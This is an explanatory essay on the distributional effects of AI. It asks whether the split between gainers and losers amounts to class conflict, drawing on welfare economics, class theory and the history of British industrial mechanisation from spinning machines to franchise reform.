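# Who gains and who loses from AI, and whether the division resembles class conflict

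## What makes a division between gainers and losers a class conflict

The conflict over the gains from artificial intelligence (AI) is a distributional conflict, a dispute about who receives the wealth that the technology creates and who bears its costs. The groups involved disagree about how fast AI should arrive, who should own it and whether the people who lose from it should be compensated. Some observers expect gains so broad that the dispute will matter little. Others expect a lasting split between those who own the machines and everyone else. They often describe this split in the language of class, which nineteenth-century Europeans used for the struggle between factory owners and workers. Still others think the comparison is a mistake because AI divides people along different lines.

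A division between gainers and losers is a class conflict when the two sides are classes. A class is a group of people with the same position in the economy, such as living from wages or living from ownership, whose interests oppose those of another such group. Many distributional conflicts do not fit this definition. When an airport adds a runway, for example, travellers gain and the people under the flight path lose, and the two sides may fight for years. This is not a class conflict, because a banker and a cleaner can both live under the flight path, sharing a grievance but not an economic position.

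### Gains, losses and compensation

In a hypothetical society of 100 people that adopts a new machine, five people own it, 35 have skills that it makes a little more productive, and 60 do work that it does more cheaply. The amounts below could be thousands of pounds a year.

| Group | People | Gain or loss each | Group total | Each, after a tax that repays the losers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | 5 | +60 | +300 | +24 |
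| Skilled users | 35 | +2 | +70 | +2 |
| Workers | 60 | −3 | −180 | 0 |
| Everyone | 100 | | +190 | |

Total income rises by 190, or 1.9 per person, but most people become poorer. Whether this counts as progress depends on the standard used to judge it.

The strictest test is named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto: a change is an improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. The machine fails this test, and would fail even if only one worker lost a penny. Almost every change fails it. The British economist Hicks (1939) pointed out in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics* that any ordinary reform in a market economy moves prices, which always hurts the people on one side of the market.

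Hicks therefore took up a weaker test from a colleague, Nicholas Kaldor. Under the Kaldor–Hicks test, a change is an improvement if the gainers could compensate the losers in full and still be better off. *Welfare Economics* (2018), an encyclopedia article, traces the idea to an argument about the Corn Laws, the restrictions on grain imports that Britain repealed in 1846 at the expense of its landlords. Roy Harrod had argued that one could call the public's gain larger than the landlords' loss only by treating everyone affected as in some sense equal. Kaldor answered that it was enough to ask whether the gainers could have compensated the landlords, which did not require weighing one person's happiness against another's.

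The machine passes this test easily. A tax of 36 on each owner raises 180, which repays every worker's loss and leaves each owner 24 ahead. The owners gain 300 in total, so even if 40 per cent of the money taxed from them were lost in the transfer, they could still repay the workers in full without being worse off than they were before the machine.

But the arithmetic does not mean that anyone has to levy the tax. The Kaldor–Hicks test requires only that the gainers could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. Kaldor regarded payment as a political question on which economists had no special authority. Hicks observed that past reforms had usually gone through amid a clash of interests and without compensation, leaving "a roll of victims". He did not conclude that the victims should always be paid. In a footnote, he considered the hard-boiled view that people should have allowed for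 such risks, and thought it was probably decisive against compensation for ordinary inventions. That view is easier to accept when an invention ruins a few people who had some warning than when it harms sixty in a hundred.

*Welfare Economics* reports two more relevant objections from the 1940s. Tibor Scitovsky showed that a change and its later reversal can both pass the test, because the change alters the prices used to measure the gain. Radomysler argued that constant use of the test might make the poor steadily poorer. The example supports this. If ten such machines arrive and the same sixty people lose each time, each of them ends up 30 worse off while total income rises by 1,900. If the gainers and losers were instead chosen at random for each machine, the average person could expect to gain 19 over all ten. The case for leaving losses uncompensated is much weaker if the losers are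 always the same people, and compensation then becomes a question about class.

### Three accounts of class

For Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels, a person's class depended on their relation to the means of production, meaning the land, machines and materials that production requires. In a note to the 1888 English edition of the *Communist Manifesto*, Engels defined the bourgeoisie as the owners of the means of production who employ wage labour, and the proletariat as those who own none and must sell their labour power to live. Class in this sense does not depend on how much a person earns or what job they do. In a chapter of *Capital* that appears in Marx's *Excerpts on Social Classes & Class Conflict*, Marx tried sorting people by source of income instead, into those who live on wages, profit and rent. He noted that this rule would also make separate classes of physicians, officials, vineyard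 owners and mine owners. The manuscript breaks off before he resolves the difficulty.

Applied to the society of 100, this account sets five owners against ninety-five people who own nothing. It puts the thirty-five skilled users in the same class as the sixty workers, although the machine helps one group and hurts the other. In *Manifesto of the Communist Party*, Marx and Engels predicted that this difference would not last. They expected machinery to wipe out distinctions between kinds of labour and push wages nearly everywhere to the same low level, and craftsmen to sink into the proletariat as new methods made their skills worthless. Much of the present argument about AI and the professions is about whether something similar will now happen.

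Marx thought that a class in the full sense needed more than a common position. He wrote that workers thrown together by industry were already a class "as against capital, but not yet for itself", and that they became a class for itself through struggle. In the *Manifesto*, workers first smash machines individually, then form unions within their trades, and eventually, with better communications, join their local fights into a national one with a party. Competition between workers repeatedly breaks up their organisation. French peasants of the 1850s had not organised in this way. They lived alike, and their interests set them against other classes, but each family worked its own plot and had little contact beyond the village. Marx compared them to potatoes in a sack and said that they were a class in one sense but not in another.

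The German sociologist Max Weber based class on the market rather than the factory. In *Social Stratification and Class Structure*, Weber (1947) argues that people share a class when they have similar chances of obtaining goods and income from what they control, whether that is a machine or a marketable skill. He distinguished property classes, whose chances depend on what they own, from acquisition classes, whose chances depend on what they can sell. Professionals, and workers whose special skills give them a near-monopoly, can belong to a privileged acquisition class. By this definition, the thirty-five skilled users form their own class and remain privileged as long as their skill is scarce.

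Weber also used a wider unit, the social class, which is a group of positions between which people move easily, either within a lifetime or from parents to children. When people rarely move between positions, children inherit their parents' loss of position, whereas the loss may be temporary when movement is easy.

Weber's definition of class does not imply conflict. His classic example of missing antagonism was the American South, where poor whites who owned no slaves did not turn against the planters and were often more hostile to Black people than the planters were. In *The Shadow of Exploitation in Weber's Class Analysis*, the American sociologist Wright (2002) makes the general point that class in Weber's scheme is an economic situation, which does not necessarily involve a sense of identity or collective action.

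In the preface to *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), the English historian E. P. Thompson described class as "something which in fact happens" in human relationships, rather than a category into which an observer sorts people. It happens when people with common experiences come to feel and say that they share interests, and that these differ from, and usually oppose, the interests of other people. Work and property largely determine those experiences, but not how people interpret them, which depends on their traditions, ideas and institutions. By this measure, most English working people became a class between 1780 and 1832. Thompson objected to theorists who first define a class and then deduce the opinions its members ought to hold.

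Some Marxists think this concedes too much. *A Flawed Conception of Class*, a critique of Thompson's preface, criticises him for denying that a class exists objectively, whether or not anyone recognises it. If a survey found that people who had lost work to AI felt no kinship with one another, Thompson would conclude that no class had yet formed, while the critic would conclude only that its members had not recognised it. A survey cannot settle which of them is using the word correctly, so it is better to measure people's position and their awareness of it separately.

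### Why small groups organise first

Sixty workers can outvote five owners, so they should be able to pass the tax of 36, but someone has to draft it, campaign for it and defend it afterwards. The economist Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that large groups are bad at this. If the campaign succeeds, every member benefits, including those who did nothing, so a rational and self-interested member leaves the work to others.

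Suppose that a campaign costs 10 and that whoever pays for one gets their way. An owner who pays the whole 10 avoids a tax of 36 and ends up 26 ahead, even if the other four owners contribute nothing. A worker who pays the whole 10 recovers 3 and ends up 7 behind. If all sixty workers split the cost, each would pay about 0.17 to gain 3, but each does better still if the other fifty-nine pay. Olson's dictionary entry *Collective Action* (2008) applies the same logic to groups of different sizes. Two firms can watch each other and strike a deal, but in a group of a million people, each would receive a millionth of the benefit of acting, and none would notice if another did not take part.

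Large groups sometimes organise, and Olson explained this by selective incentives, meaning rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes. A union can make membership a condition of the job and put pickets at the gate. A medical association can offer journals, referrals and insurance. The unemployed cannot offer such incentives because they have no job on which to set conditions and no workplace where they naturally gather, and Olson found no country in which they had organised. Physicians and lawyers usually organise before unions appear, and skilled workers before unskilled ones, so collective action generally favours people who are already well placed.

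Olson used this argument against both Marx and some of Marx's critics. According to the sociologist C. Wright Mills, class action requires people to recognise their class interests, reject those of other classes as illegitimate, and be ready to use collective political means. Mills saw widespread apathy and concluded that Marx had overestimated how rational people are. Olson replied that rational people would be apathetic. A worker may fully understand the class interest and still decline to risk anything for it.

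The evidence on group size is more mixed than Olson's theory implies. Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, note that very large constituencies in the United States, such as Black Americans or women, have produced much larger movements than small ones such as Armenian Americans. They attribute this to larger groups having more resources and more people who might contribute them. *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited* reports laboratory experiments in which groups of up to 100 people provided a shared benefit as small groups did, even though each member had almost no influence on the result. Taking part in a laboratory game is much less demanding than going on strike, so the experiments do not refute Olson's theory, but they do suggest that a group can overcome the handicap of size.

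According to Weber, a class organises more easily when its opponent is close at hand, when many people share a similar situation, when they can readily meet, as in a factory, and when leaders, often from outside the class, set goals that anyone can understand. The nearness of the opponent explains why, as Weber noticed, workers organise against managers, who also work for their living, rather than against shareholders, who draw income without working. Freelance translators who lose commissions to software have no manager to confront and no shared workplace where they can meet.

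### Six tests

These accounts yield six questions to ask of any division between gainers and losers.

1. Shared economic position: do the members of each side get their living in the same way, whether from property, a scarce skill or ordinary wages?
2. Opposed interests: does one side lose by what the other side wants?
3. Awareness: do the members know that they share a position and an opponent? Marxists call this class consciousness.
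4. Organisation: do they have unions, parties or associations that can act for them?
5. Leverage: can they win concessions by withholding something that others need, such as work, votes or peace?
6. Permanence: will the same people, and perhaps their children, stay on the losing side?

The writers require different conditions for a class. Weber requires only a shared position. Marx adds opposed interests and, for a class "for itself", awareness and organisation. Thompson holds that a class does not exist until its members have this awareness. None of them made leverage part of the definition, and rightly, since a group can fight as a class and lose. Leverage affects the outcome, which is why the prospect of AI that could do strikers' work matters so much. Permanence affects the stakes, because people who expect to be on the winning side next year have less reason to fight over this year's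 division.

Real groups usually pass some of these tests and fail others. The peasants Marx described shared a position and had interests opposed to those of other classes, but they were not organised. Physicians share a position, have strong associations and can withhold a service everyone needs, but their dispute with patients over fees is hardly a class conflict. The unemployed share an interest but have no work to withhold, though they can vote or riot, and many leave the group when they find a job. The hand-loom weavers and machine-breakers of industrial Britain are harder to classify, because historians still disagree about how far their protests belonged to one movement.

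### The groups at issue in AI

Capital owners, whose income comes mainly from assets such as shares, land or data centres (buildings full of computers that run AI), most resemble the five in the example, and AI firms belong in the same group. Many of the firms' staff earn a salary but also hold shares in their employer, so Marx's definition places them on both sides.

AI can do much of the work of exposed professionals, such as programmers, translators and lawyers, but this does not determine whether they gain or lose. The same software may replace one lawyer and let another take on twice as many clients, so a single profession can contain both skilled users and displaced workers, whose interests are opposed. Manual workers, from plumbers to warehouse pickers, have more to fear from capable robots than from software that handles text.

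Age divides people in another way. Young people have yet to start their careers, while older people have had longer to build up savings, and a retiree's pension fund may own shares in a company that has stopped hiring graduates. Communities that host data centres, like those near airports, are affected because of where they are, whatever their members do for a living. They live with the building and its demand for power and water.

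Countries are not classes either, but the division between countries with an AI industry and countries without one may matter more than any of these divisions. In the society of 100, a single parliament could tax the owners and compensate the workers. If the five owners live in one country and the sixty workers in another, the gain is just as large and the compensation just as affordable, but the workers cannot vote for the parliament that could levy the tax.

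## Machines, enclosure and revolt in Britain, 1780–1850

Most comparisons between AI and earlier technology start with the British cotton industry, which mechanised spinning in the late eighteenth century and weaving in the early nineteenth. Both optimists and pessimists can cite the handloom weavers, who prospered in the 1790s because spinning machines had made yarn cheap, but thirty years later worked longer hours for a fraction of the money. Meanwhile, landowners enclosed common land and farmers bought threshing machines, and in 1830 farm labourers attacked hundreds of the machines.

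### From cheap yarn to the power loom

Cotton is spun into yarn, which is then woven into cloth. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) traces how quickly machines took over spinning. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work. Samuel Crompton's mule, a machine that spun many threads at once, reduced this to 2,000 hours in 1780. A larger version took 1,000 hours around 1790, and mules with mechanical power took about 300 around 1795.

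Some spinners attacked spinning machines in the 1770s. Cotton spinners also complained to a parliamentary committee that reported in 1780. They said the poor owned the small machines, called jennies, while the rich owned the large patent machines. A jenny fitted in a cottage but the patent machines needed a factory, so the spinners were objecting to who owned the machines as much as to losing work.

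The attacks on spinning machines stopped after riots in 1779. The historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, thought they stopped because trade grew fast enough for weaving to absorb anyone the machines displaced. Many economists of the time concluded that all machinery would be similarly painless.

The economic historian Schneider, in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, disputes this. Around 1770, about 700,000 people in Britain, or 8 per cent of the population, spun wool, cotton or flax by hand. Nearly all were women, and many spun in the months when farms had no work for them. Of 1,563 parishes that answered a government survey for 1834, 34 per cent reported little or irregular work for women and 14 per cent reported none. Schneider also compared places covered by both this survey and the writer Arthur Young's travel accounts from around 1770.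 Work for women was scarce or irregular in only one of them when Young visited, but in half by the 1830s.

Population and access to land also changed over those sixty years, so the comparison cannot show how many jobs spinning machines alone destroyed. But it does make the Hammonds' account hard to accept for spinners as a whole. Hand weaving of cotton employed about 240,000 people at its peak, roughly a third of the number who had once spun, and many of these weavers had never been spinners.

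Those who did take up weaving made a good living at first. The trade was easy to learn, families could do it at home, and the new mills produced more yarn than the existing weavers could use. Allen's *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (2017) puts the number of handloom weavers at 37,000 in 1780 and 95,000 in 1792. For about twenty years from the late 1790s, weavers earned much more than building labourers.

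Allen argues that this prosperity brought about its own end. The first power looms were inefficient, and there was little point in using them when weavers were cheap. High earnings made the looms worth using, so inventors could sell them sooner and improve them afterwards. In Weber's terms, the weavers were a privileged acquisition class, and the high price of their work gave employers a reason to replace them.

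Handloom weavers' average weekly earnings fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820. Prices changed much less, and Acemoglu and Johnson calculate that real wages more than halved. A parliamentary committee of 1835 calculated that a weaver's weekly income could buy 281 pounds of food in the years around 1800 and 103 pounds in the years around 1820, averaging over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. Factory workers in cotton earned about 120 pence a week throughout, so weavers went from earning twice as much as factory workers to earning less.

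The power loom cannot have caused all of this. In 1820 Britain had only 14,150 power looms, and about 11,000 people worked in factory weaving. By then the number of handloom weavers had risen to 240,000, from 184,000 in 1806. Overcrowding in a trade that almost anyone could enter probably caused much of the early damage. Allen dates the collapse later than Acemoglu and Johnson do, to the years after 1815 and above all the 1820s, which fits the spread of the machines better. Between about 1815 and 1845, the share of cotton cloth made on power looms rose from 5 to 95 per cent.

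Few weavers left the trade while their earnings were falling. Some disliked factory discipline, which meant they could no longer choose their own hours or work alongside their families. Most also had no other work to go to. Spinning was already mechanised, power looms needed few attendants, and factories preferred women and children, whose labour was cheaper and whom managers found easier to control. Weavers had earlier gained from spinning machines, which created a shortage of weavers, but the power loom created no comparable shortage in the next stage of production.

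### Ricardo's reversal

David Ricardo, the most influential British economist of the period, told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he withdrew that view in a new chapter on machinery in the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He wrote that workers' belief that machines often harmed them was "not founded on prejudice and error".

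Nobody has identified when Ricardo changed his mind. The economist John Barton had put a similar argument to him in 1817 and he had rejected it, so Acemoglu and Johnson think events were more likely to have persuaded him. Ricardo sat on the parliamentary committee on the Poor Laws, the system of relief for the destitute, when weavers were protesting loudly about their wages.

His argument uses the example of a capitalist who produces food and other necessities and spends £13,000 a year on wages. The workers produce goods worth £15,000, which leaves him a profit of £2,000. One year he has half of them build a machine worth £7,500, while the other half produce goods worth £7,500. He takes his usual £2,000 out of the goods and has £5,500 left for wages.

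| | Before the machine | After the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings, tools and machine | £7,000 | £14,500 |
| Money for wages | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Goods produced each year | £15,000 | £7,500 |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 |

The capitalist has lost nothing, and he gains if the machine lowers the price of the goods he buys. But at the old wage, he can employ only 42 per cent as many people as before. Each produces about 18 per cent more, since £5,500 of wages now yields £7,500 of goods.

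The example assumes that the capitalist pays for the machine with money that would otherwise have gone on wages. Ricardo thought capitalists usually paid for machines out of new savings, which would not shrink the wage fund. He also expected higher profits to lead to more saving and eventually to more jobs. He opposed discouraging machinery because owners would then take their capital abroad, where it would employ no British workers.

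Acemoglu and Johnson explain the same result without assuming a fixed fund for wages. Suppose ten handloom weavers make 100 pieces of cloth a week and an eleventh would make ten more. A factory makes 120 pieces with three workers. Output per worker rises from 10 to 40, but a fourth worker would have no loom to tend and would add almost nothing, so the owner hires three. Hiring and wages depend on what one more worker would add (marginal productivity), not on output per worker (average productivity). Automation can raise average productivity while lowering marginal productivity.

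Two things can offset the loss. Cheaper output can increase demand for work that people still do by hand, as cheap yarn did for weaving, and new technology can create tasks that only people can do. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, such tasks became widespread in Britain only after about 1850. They add that workers also need the power to claim a share of the gains, a point Ricardo largely ignored.

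### Machinery as a weapon against strikes

The power that machines gave employers over workers was central for Marx, who called machines "the most powerful weapon for repressing strikes" in *Capital Volume One*. A strike works only if the employer cannot easily replace the strikers. A machine that does the skilled part of a job lets the employer hire people without special skills, who are easier to replace, so the workers who remain lose bargaining power along with those who leave.

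His main example is the self-acting mule, a spinning machine that needed far less skill than earlier mules. Factories that installed it could dismiss most of their male spinners and keep adolescents and children. Andrew Ure, a writer who admired the factory system, praised it for restoring order and teaching rebellious workers "docility". James Nasmyth, an engineer and manufacturer, introduced automatic machine tools after long strikes by engineers in 1851. He told a commission on trade unions that he had cut the number of adult men in his works from 1,500 to 750 and that his profits had risen considerably.

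These witnesses show that some employers wanted machines for this purpose. They cannot show how many of the machines employers would have bought anyway because machines were cheaper than workers. Allen explains the power loom by high earnings alone, without appealing to strikes. The two accounts are compatible, since a strike is one way labour becomes expensive, and both imply that the best-paid and best-organised workers were at particular risk.

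Marx also considered machine-breaking an early mistake, and wrote that workers needed time and experience to learn to attack the way owners used machines instead of the machines themselves. The cotton spinners' complaint about who owned the patent machines suggests that some spinners understood the difference by 1780.

### Enclosure

Rural workers lost access to land as well as work. According to a Hoover Institution essay, more than a third of English parishes in 1750 still had open fields, in which each farmer held scattered strips, and commons, which the whole community could use. Enclosure, which replaced these shared rights with private, consolidated farms, had once required unanimous local agreement. But from about 1700, according to NBER's *Enclosure of Rural England Boosted Productivity and Inequality*, the owners of three-quarters of an area's land by value could ask Parliament to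 enclose the rest over their neighbours' objections. This meant a few large owners could outvote a village.

Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2022), in *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures*, found that parishes enclosed by Act of Parliament had significantly higher crop yields and more unequal landholding. According to a summary published by the Cato Institute, earlier research on Northamptonshire found that the number of small landowners fell by 21 per cent in enclosed parishes and did not change in the others. Enclosure was expensive, and smallholders who could not borrow had to sell. Some villagers received nothing for their rights because the rights were hard to prove or the process did not recognise them. The gain in yields makes it plausible that enclosure would pass the Kaldor–Hicks test, but the gainers did not compensate all the losers.

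Historians disagree about what happened to the labourers. In Marx's account, landowners drove them off the land to make room for sheep, and the displaced labourers became the factory workforce. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, argues instead that parliamentary enclosure did not drive workers away, and that poor relief paid men to stay in the countryside. Even labourers who stayed may have become more dependent on wages. A family that kept a cow on the common could get through a winter without work more easily than one that had only its earnings.

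### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

In winter, farm labourers threshed grain by hand, using a flail to separate it from the husk. This work provided up to half of their winter income. A horse-driven threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times. Farmers used women and boys to operate the machines, which created no new skilled jobs for the men they replaced.

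In August 1830, labourers in Kent began to riot. Over the next two years, there were more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on local authorities across 45 counties. Contemporaries called them the Swing riots, after "Captain Swing", the fictitious name signed on threatening letters to farmers. Historians have blamed machines, enclosure, poor relief, bad harvests and the news of revolution in France. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) tries to isolate the effect of the machines.

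No census of threshing machines existed, so the researchers searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to 1830 for the words "threshing machine". They found 549 advertisements, either for farms that came with a machine or from manufacturers who listed their customers. They added machines mentioned in official surveys of agriculture and compared the result with records of the riots in 9,674 parishes. The probability of a riot was 13.6 per cent in parishes without a recorded machine and 26.1 per cent in parishes with one.

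That difference alone does not prove that machines caused riots. Farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying machines, which would hide part of the effect, or some districts may have had both machines and discontent for unrelated reasons. Caprettini and Voth therefore looked for an instrument, something that influenced where farmers bought machines but had no other connection with rioting, and chose heavy clay soil. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which British farmers found harder to grow on heavy clay. Parishes entirely on heavy soil had about half as many machines and half as many riots as parishes with no heavy soil.

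Soil is useful for this purpose because neither riots nor farmers' fear of riots could change it. It was also unrelated to population density, occupations, spending on poor relief and unrest before 1830. The last of these matters most because, if clay parishes had simply been calmer places, they should have been calmer in earlier decades too.

The method still assumes that soil affected the riots only through the machines, and no statistical test can prove this. For example, wheat districts may have suffered more from the poor harvest of 1830, and the absence of earlier unrest would not rule that out. The method also cannot explain individual motives, or why most parishes with a machine remained quiet.

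The size of the effect is also uncertain, much more so than its direction. A plain comparison with controls links each recorded machine to about 0.4 extra riots, whereas the estimate based on soil is about 6.5. Caprettini and Voth attribute much of the gap to machines missing from the records. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of them appear in the advertisements. If the records missed machines at that rate everywhere, each recorded machine represents about nine real ones, and the higher estimate falls to roughly 0.7 riots per machine.

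The study also found that the link between machines and riots was three times as strong in parishes far from a manufacturing town as in those nearby, where displaced labourers could look for other work. It was also stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the land. The soil method was too weak for these smaller samples, so both results are ordinary correlations, which Caprettini and Voth call suggestive. The results fit the idea that people riot over a lost livelihood when they cannot find other work or fall back on common land.

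### Why the British state sided with the owners

The Luddites, who took their name from a mythical leader, Ned Ludd, began breaking knitting frames in Nottinghamshire in 1811. Cloth finishers in Yorkshire and weavers in Lancashire then attacked other machines. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812. Marx blamed the movement chiefly on the power loom, but Britain had only about 2,400 power looms in 1813, and many Luddites never saw one. His claim that the attacks gave ministers a pretext for harsh repression is better supported. The government responded similarly to the later Swing riots. The army suppressed them, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

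Peaceful protest fared little better. In August 1819, about 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to demand parliamentary reform, many of them angry about weavers' wages. Cavalry charged the crowd in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre. According to Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?*, they killed up to 18 people and injured hundreds.

Fewer than one in ten British men could vote before 1832, and landowners dominated Parliament. Acemoglu and Johnson point out that the law stopped workers from combining to bargain over wages, but nobody enforced it against factory owners who agreed not to hire each other's former employees. Ricardo's argument about capital moving abroad gave ministers another reason to protect machinery, since a country that rejected machines would lose trade to countries that used them.

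Other governments had made the opposite choice and banned machines. Marx lists bans on the ribbon loom, which let one inexperienced boy weave many ribbons at once. The town council of Leiden banned it after weavers rioted, an imperial edict of 1685 banned it throughout Germany, and Saxony did not openly allow it until 1765. According to one sixteenth-century story, the mayor of Danzig had the loom's inventor secretly strangled or drowned because he feared the machine would put workmen out of work.

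The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that rulers who block technology are often protecting their own power. Factories and railways create wealthy rivals and bring discontented people together in cities, so a ruler who fears being overthrown may prefer a poorer country. They cite the monarchies of Austria and Russia, which held back railways and industry in the early nineteenth century. Rulers who feel secure, or who need industry to withstand a foreign enemy, have less reason to block technology.

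The ribbon loom fits their theory only partly, because the authorities who banned it seem to have feared unemployed weavers more than new industrialists. In Leiden, the threat of disorder won the weavers protection. Luddites and farm labourers posed a similar threat in Britain, but the government had enough soldiers to ignore it.

### The dispute over the Engels' pause

The weavers were ruined, but this does not show that British workers as a whole lost. Allen argued in 2009 that workers overall gained very little for decades. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 per cent and real wages by 12 per cent. He called this the Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of the English working class in the 1840s. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent.

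In Allen's model, inequality was part of how the economy grew. New technology made capital more valuable, which raised profits, and capitalists invested much of those profits in more machines and buildings. Around the middle of the nineteenth century, once investment had caught up with what the technology required, wages began to rise with output. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60 per cent in the late eighteenth century to about half by the mid-nineteenth, and then recovered.

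In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020), the economic historian Crafts used newer estimates of national income and reached a different conclusion. His correction depends on prices, because the labour share is the average wage divided by output per worker, and the calculation is valid only if both are measured at the same prices. Allen had adjusted wages for the prices of what workers bought, such as food. Britain produced a great deal of cotton cloth, whose price was falling fast, so wages grew more slowly when measured in food than when measured in the goods British workers made.

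The choice of prices makes a large difference. Output per worker was 44 per cent higher in 1840 than in 1770, while wages had risen by 27 per cent measured by the cost of living and by 40 per cent measured by the prices of British output. The labour share falls only from 61 to 59 per cent when wages are measured by output prices, but would appear to fall to about 54 per cent when they are measured by the cost of living. Allen had anticipated part of this objection and reported that the share also fell in figures not adjusted for prices, from 50 per cent in 1801 to 45 per cent in 1841. The two sides also rely on different estimates of national income, so the choice of prices does not settle the whole dispute.

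According to Crafts, profits rose from 17 to 31 per cent of national income between 1770 and 1860, mainly at the expense of landlords, whose share fell from 22 to 8.5 per cent. Wages grew slowly because productivity did, and steam power contributed almost nothing to growth before 1830. Population was growing so fast that, by earlier experience, real wages should have fallen by about a quarter between 1770 and 1820, but they rose by 12 per cent. Workers would have seen little progress over those fifty years, but they might have been considerably poorer without industrialisation.

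Other historians find larger gains. Crafts cites estimates for 1780 to 1840 of 46.5 per cent by Gregory Clark and 35 per cent by Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, though he sees no good reason to prefer their wage data. Allen rejects Clark's series, and Acemoglu and Johnson also side with the pessimists, dating steady growth in real wages from the 1830s. The weavers lost whichever estimate is right. Crafts thinks the period is a poor precedent for a labour-replacing technology, but he calls the effect of machines on some workers "devastating" and accepts that threshing machines provoked the Swing riots.

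### Which workers met the six tests

The hand spinners were all in the same position and probably lost the most, yet they organised least. They worked in scattered cottages, often combined spinning with other jobs, and had no single employer to confront. Their interests also conflicted with those of the weavers, who gained from the cheap yarn that put spinners out of work, and a spinner and a weaver might live in the same house. For many of these women the loss was permanent. Schneider thinks this is an important reason women's paid employment in Britain did not return to its earlier level until the 1980s.

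The weavers came closer to being a class, but only as they became poorer. In the good years, many resembled small businesspeople who sold cloth and chose their own hours. By 1819 they shared a grievance, petitioned Parliament and joined mass meetings for the vote, which meets the test of awareness and part of the test of organisation. But they had almost no leverage, because employers could easily replace strikers, first with other weavers and then with machines.

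Farm labourers in 1830 had a close and visible opponent in the farmer who bought the machine. Riots spread outwards from the first village, so labourers evidently learned from one another. But they had no lasting organisation, and those near a town could leave. They could disturb the peace by burning and breaking things, which frightened the authorities but did not stop the army.

Whether these groups formed one class depends on the definition of class. All of them came to depend on wages, or on work that a richer person controlled, which is enough to make them a class "against capital" in Marx's sense. The soil and riot records cannot show whether most English working people shared an awareness of class by 1832, as Thompson claimed, because a labourer who broke the machine on the next farm may have known nothing of weavers in Lancashire.

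The number of handloom weavers fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850, and few of those who lost the trade in middle age can have recovered their earlier income. But their children entered an economy in which real wages were rising. The general descent into the proletariat that Marx and Engels predicted had not happened by 1846. Crafts reports estimates that workers made up 61 per cent of families in both 1798 and 1846, while the lower middle class grew from 9 to 15 per cent. British machines also ruined the cotton weavers of India, who had no vote in the Parliament that protected the machines. Most British workers had no vote either until the later nineteenth century, when they also gained unions strong enough to bargain.

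## How workers won a share, and how displaced workers later voted, 1850–2022

By 1914 most British men could vote, unions could strike legally, and Parliament had introduced state pensions, health insurance and unemployment insurance. The handloom weavers had none of these. The early concessions came from a Parliament of landowners and employers, the same groups that had sent soldiers against the machine-breakers. Scholars disagree about why they gave way. Some credit fear of revolution, some the need to win a majority of votes, and others the strength of unions and labour parties.

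### Why money without votes may not prevent a revolt

An elite that fears a revolt can offer the poor money and keep its monopoly on power. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that this often fails because the poor have no reason to trust the offer when the elite can stop paying once the danger has passed. The vote addresses this commitment problem by letting the poor set taxes themselves, even when there is no threat of revolt.

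An example with invented numbers shows how their model works. In a society of 100 people, twenty rich people each have an income of 110 and eighty poor people each have 10, so the average is 30. The government divides any tax revenue equally among everyone. It cannot tax income at more than 40 per cent, because people would then move their assets into activities it cannot tax. A revolution would give the poor everything the rich own but destroy 60 per cent of the economy.

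| | Each poor person | Each rich person |
|---|---|---|
| Elite rule without taxes | 10 | 110 |
| The highest possible tax | 18 | 78 |
| After a revolution | 15 | 0 |

The poor would get 15 from a revolution, compared with 10 now, so they will revolt if they get the chance. Such chances are rare because many people must be ready to act together, as they might be during a slump or after a lost war. Suppose one comes in one year out of ten and the elite pays the poor only in those years. The poor would then average 10.8 over time, which is still less than they would get from a revolution. The elite must therefore extend the vote, which costs each rich person 32 a year but lets them keep the other 78.

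If the threat instead returned in nine years out of ten, the payments would average 17.2, and the poor would accept them without the vote. In this example, the poor accept payments alone if the threat is present in more than five years out of eight. The model therefore implies, oddly, that workers who are always ready to revolt are less likely to win the vote than workers who can threaten to only occasionally.

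Acemoglu and Robinson use this result to explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, introduced social insurance under its chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, while an oligarchy kept control of the government until the end of the First World War. Britain and France had weaker labour movements and extended the vote. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) notes that the two economists have since corrected the proposition behind this result. The sharp cut-off is therefore less certain than the general point that a brief threat makes promises hard to believe.

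### What poorer voters want, and what unions add

Meltzer and Richard (1981), in *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government*, ask how much redistribution a democracy will choose. When everyone pays the same tax rate and receives an equal share of the revenue, people with below-average incomes gain. In the society above, a 10 per cent tax would take 1 from each poor person and 11 from each rich person, and give 3 back to each person.

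Under majority rule, the outcome depends on the median voter, the person in the middle when voters are ranked by income. If only the rich can vote, the median voter earns 110 and wants no tax. If everyone can vote, the median voter earns 10 and wants a high tax, though not so high that people stop working and revenue falls. The model predicts more redistribution when poorer people gain the vote and when average income rises further above the median. *Does the median voter model explain the size of government?* tested the inequality prediction on American states between 1979 and 1991 and found little evidence for it.

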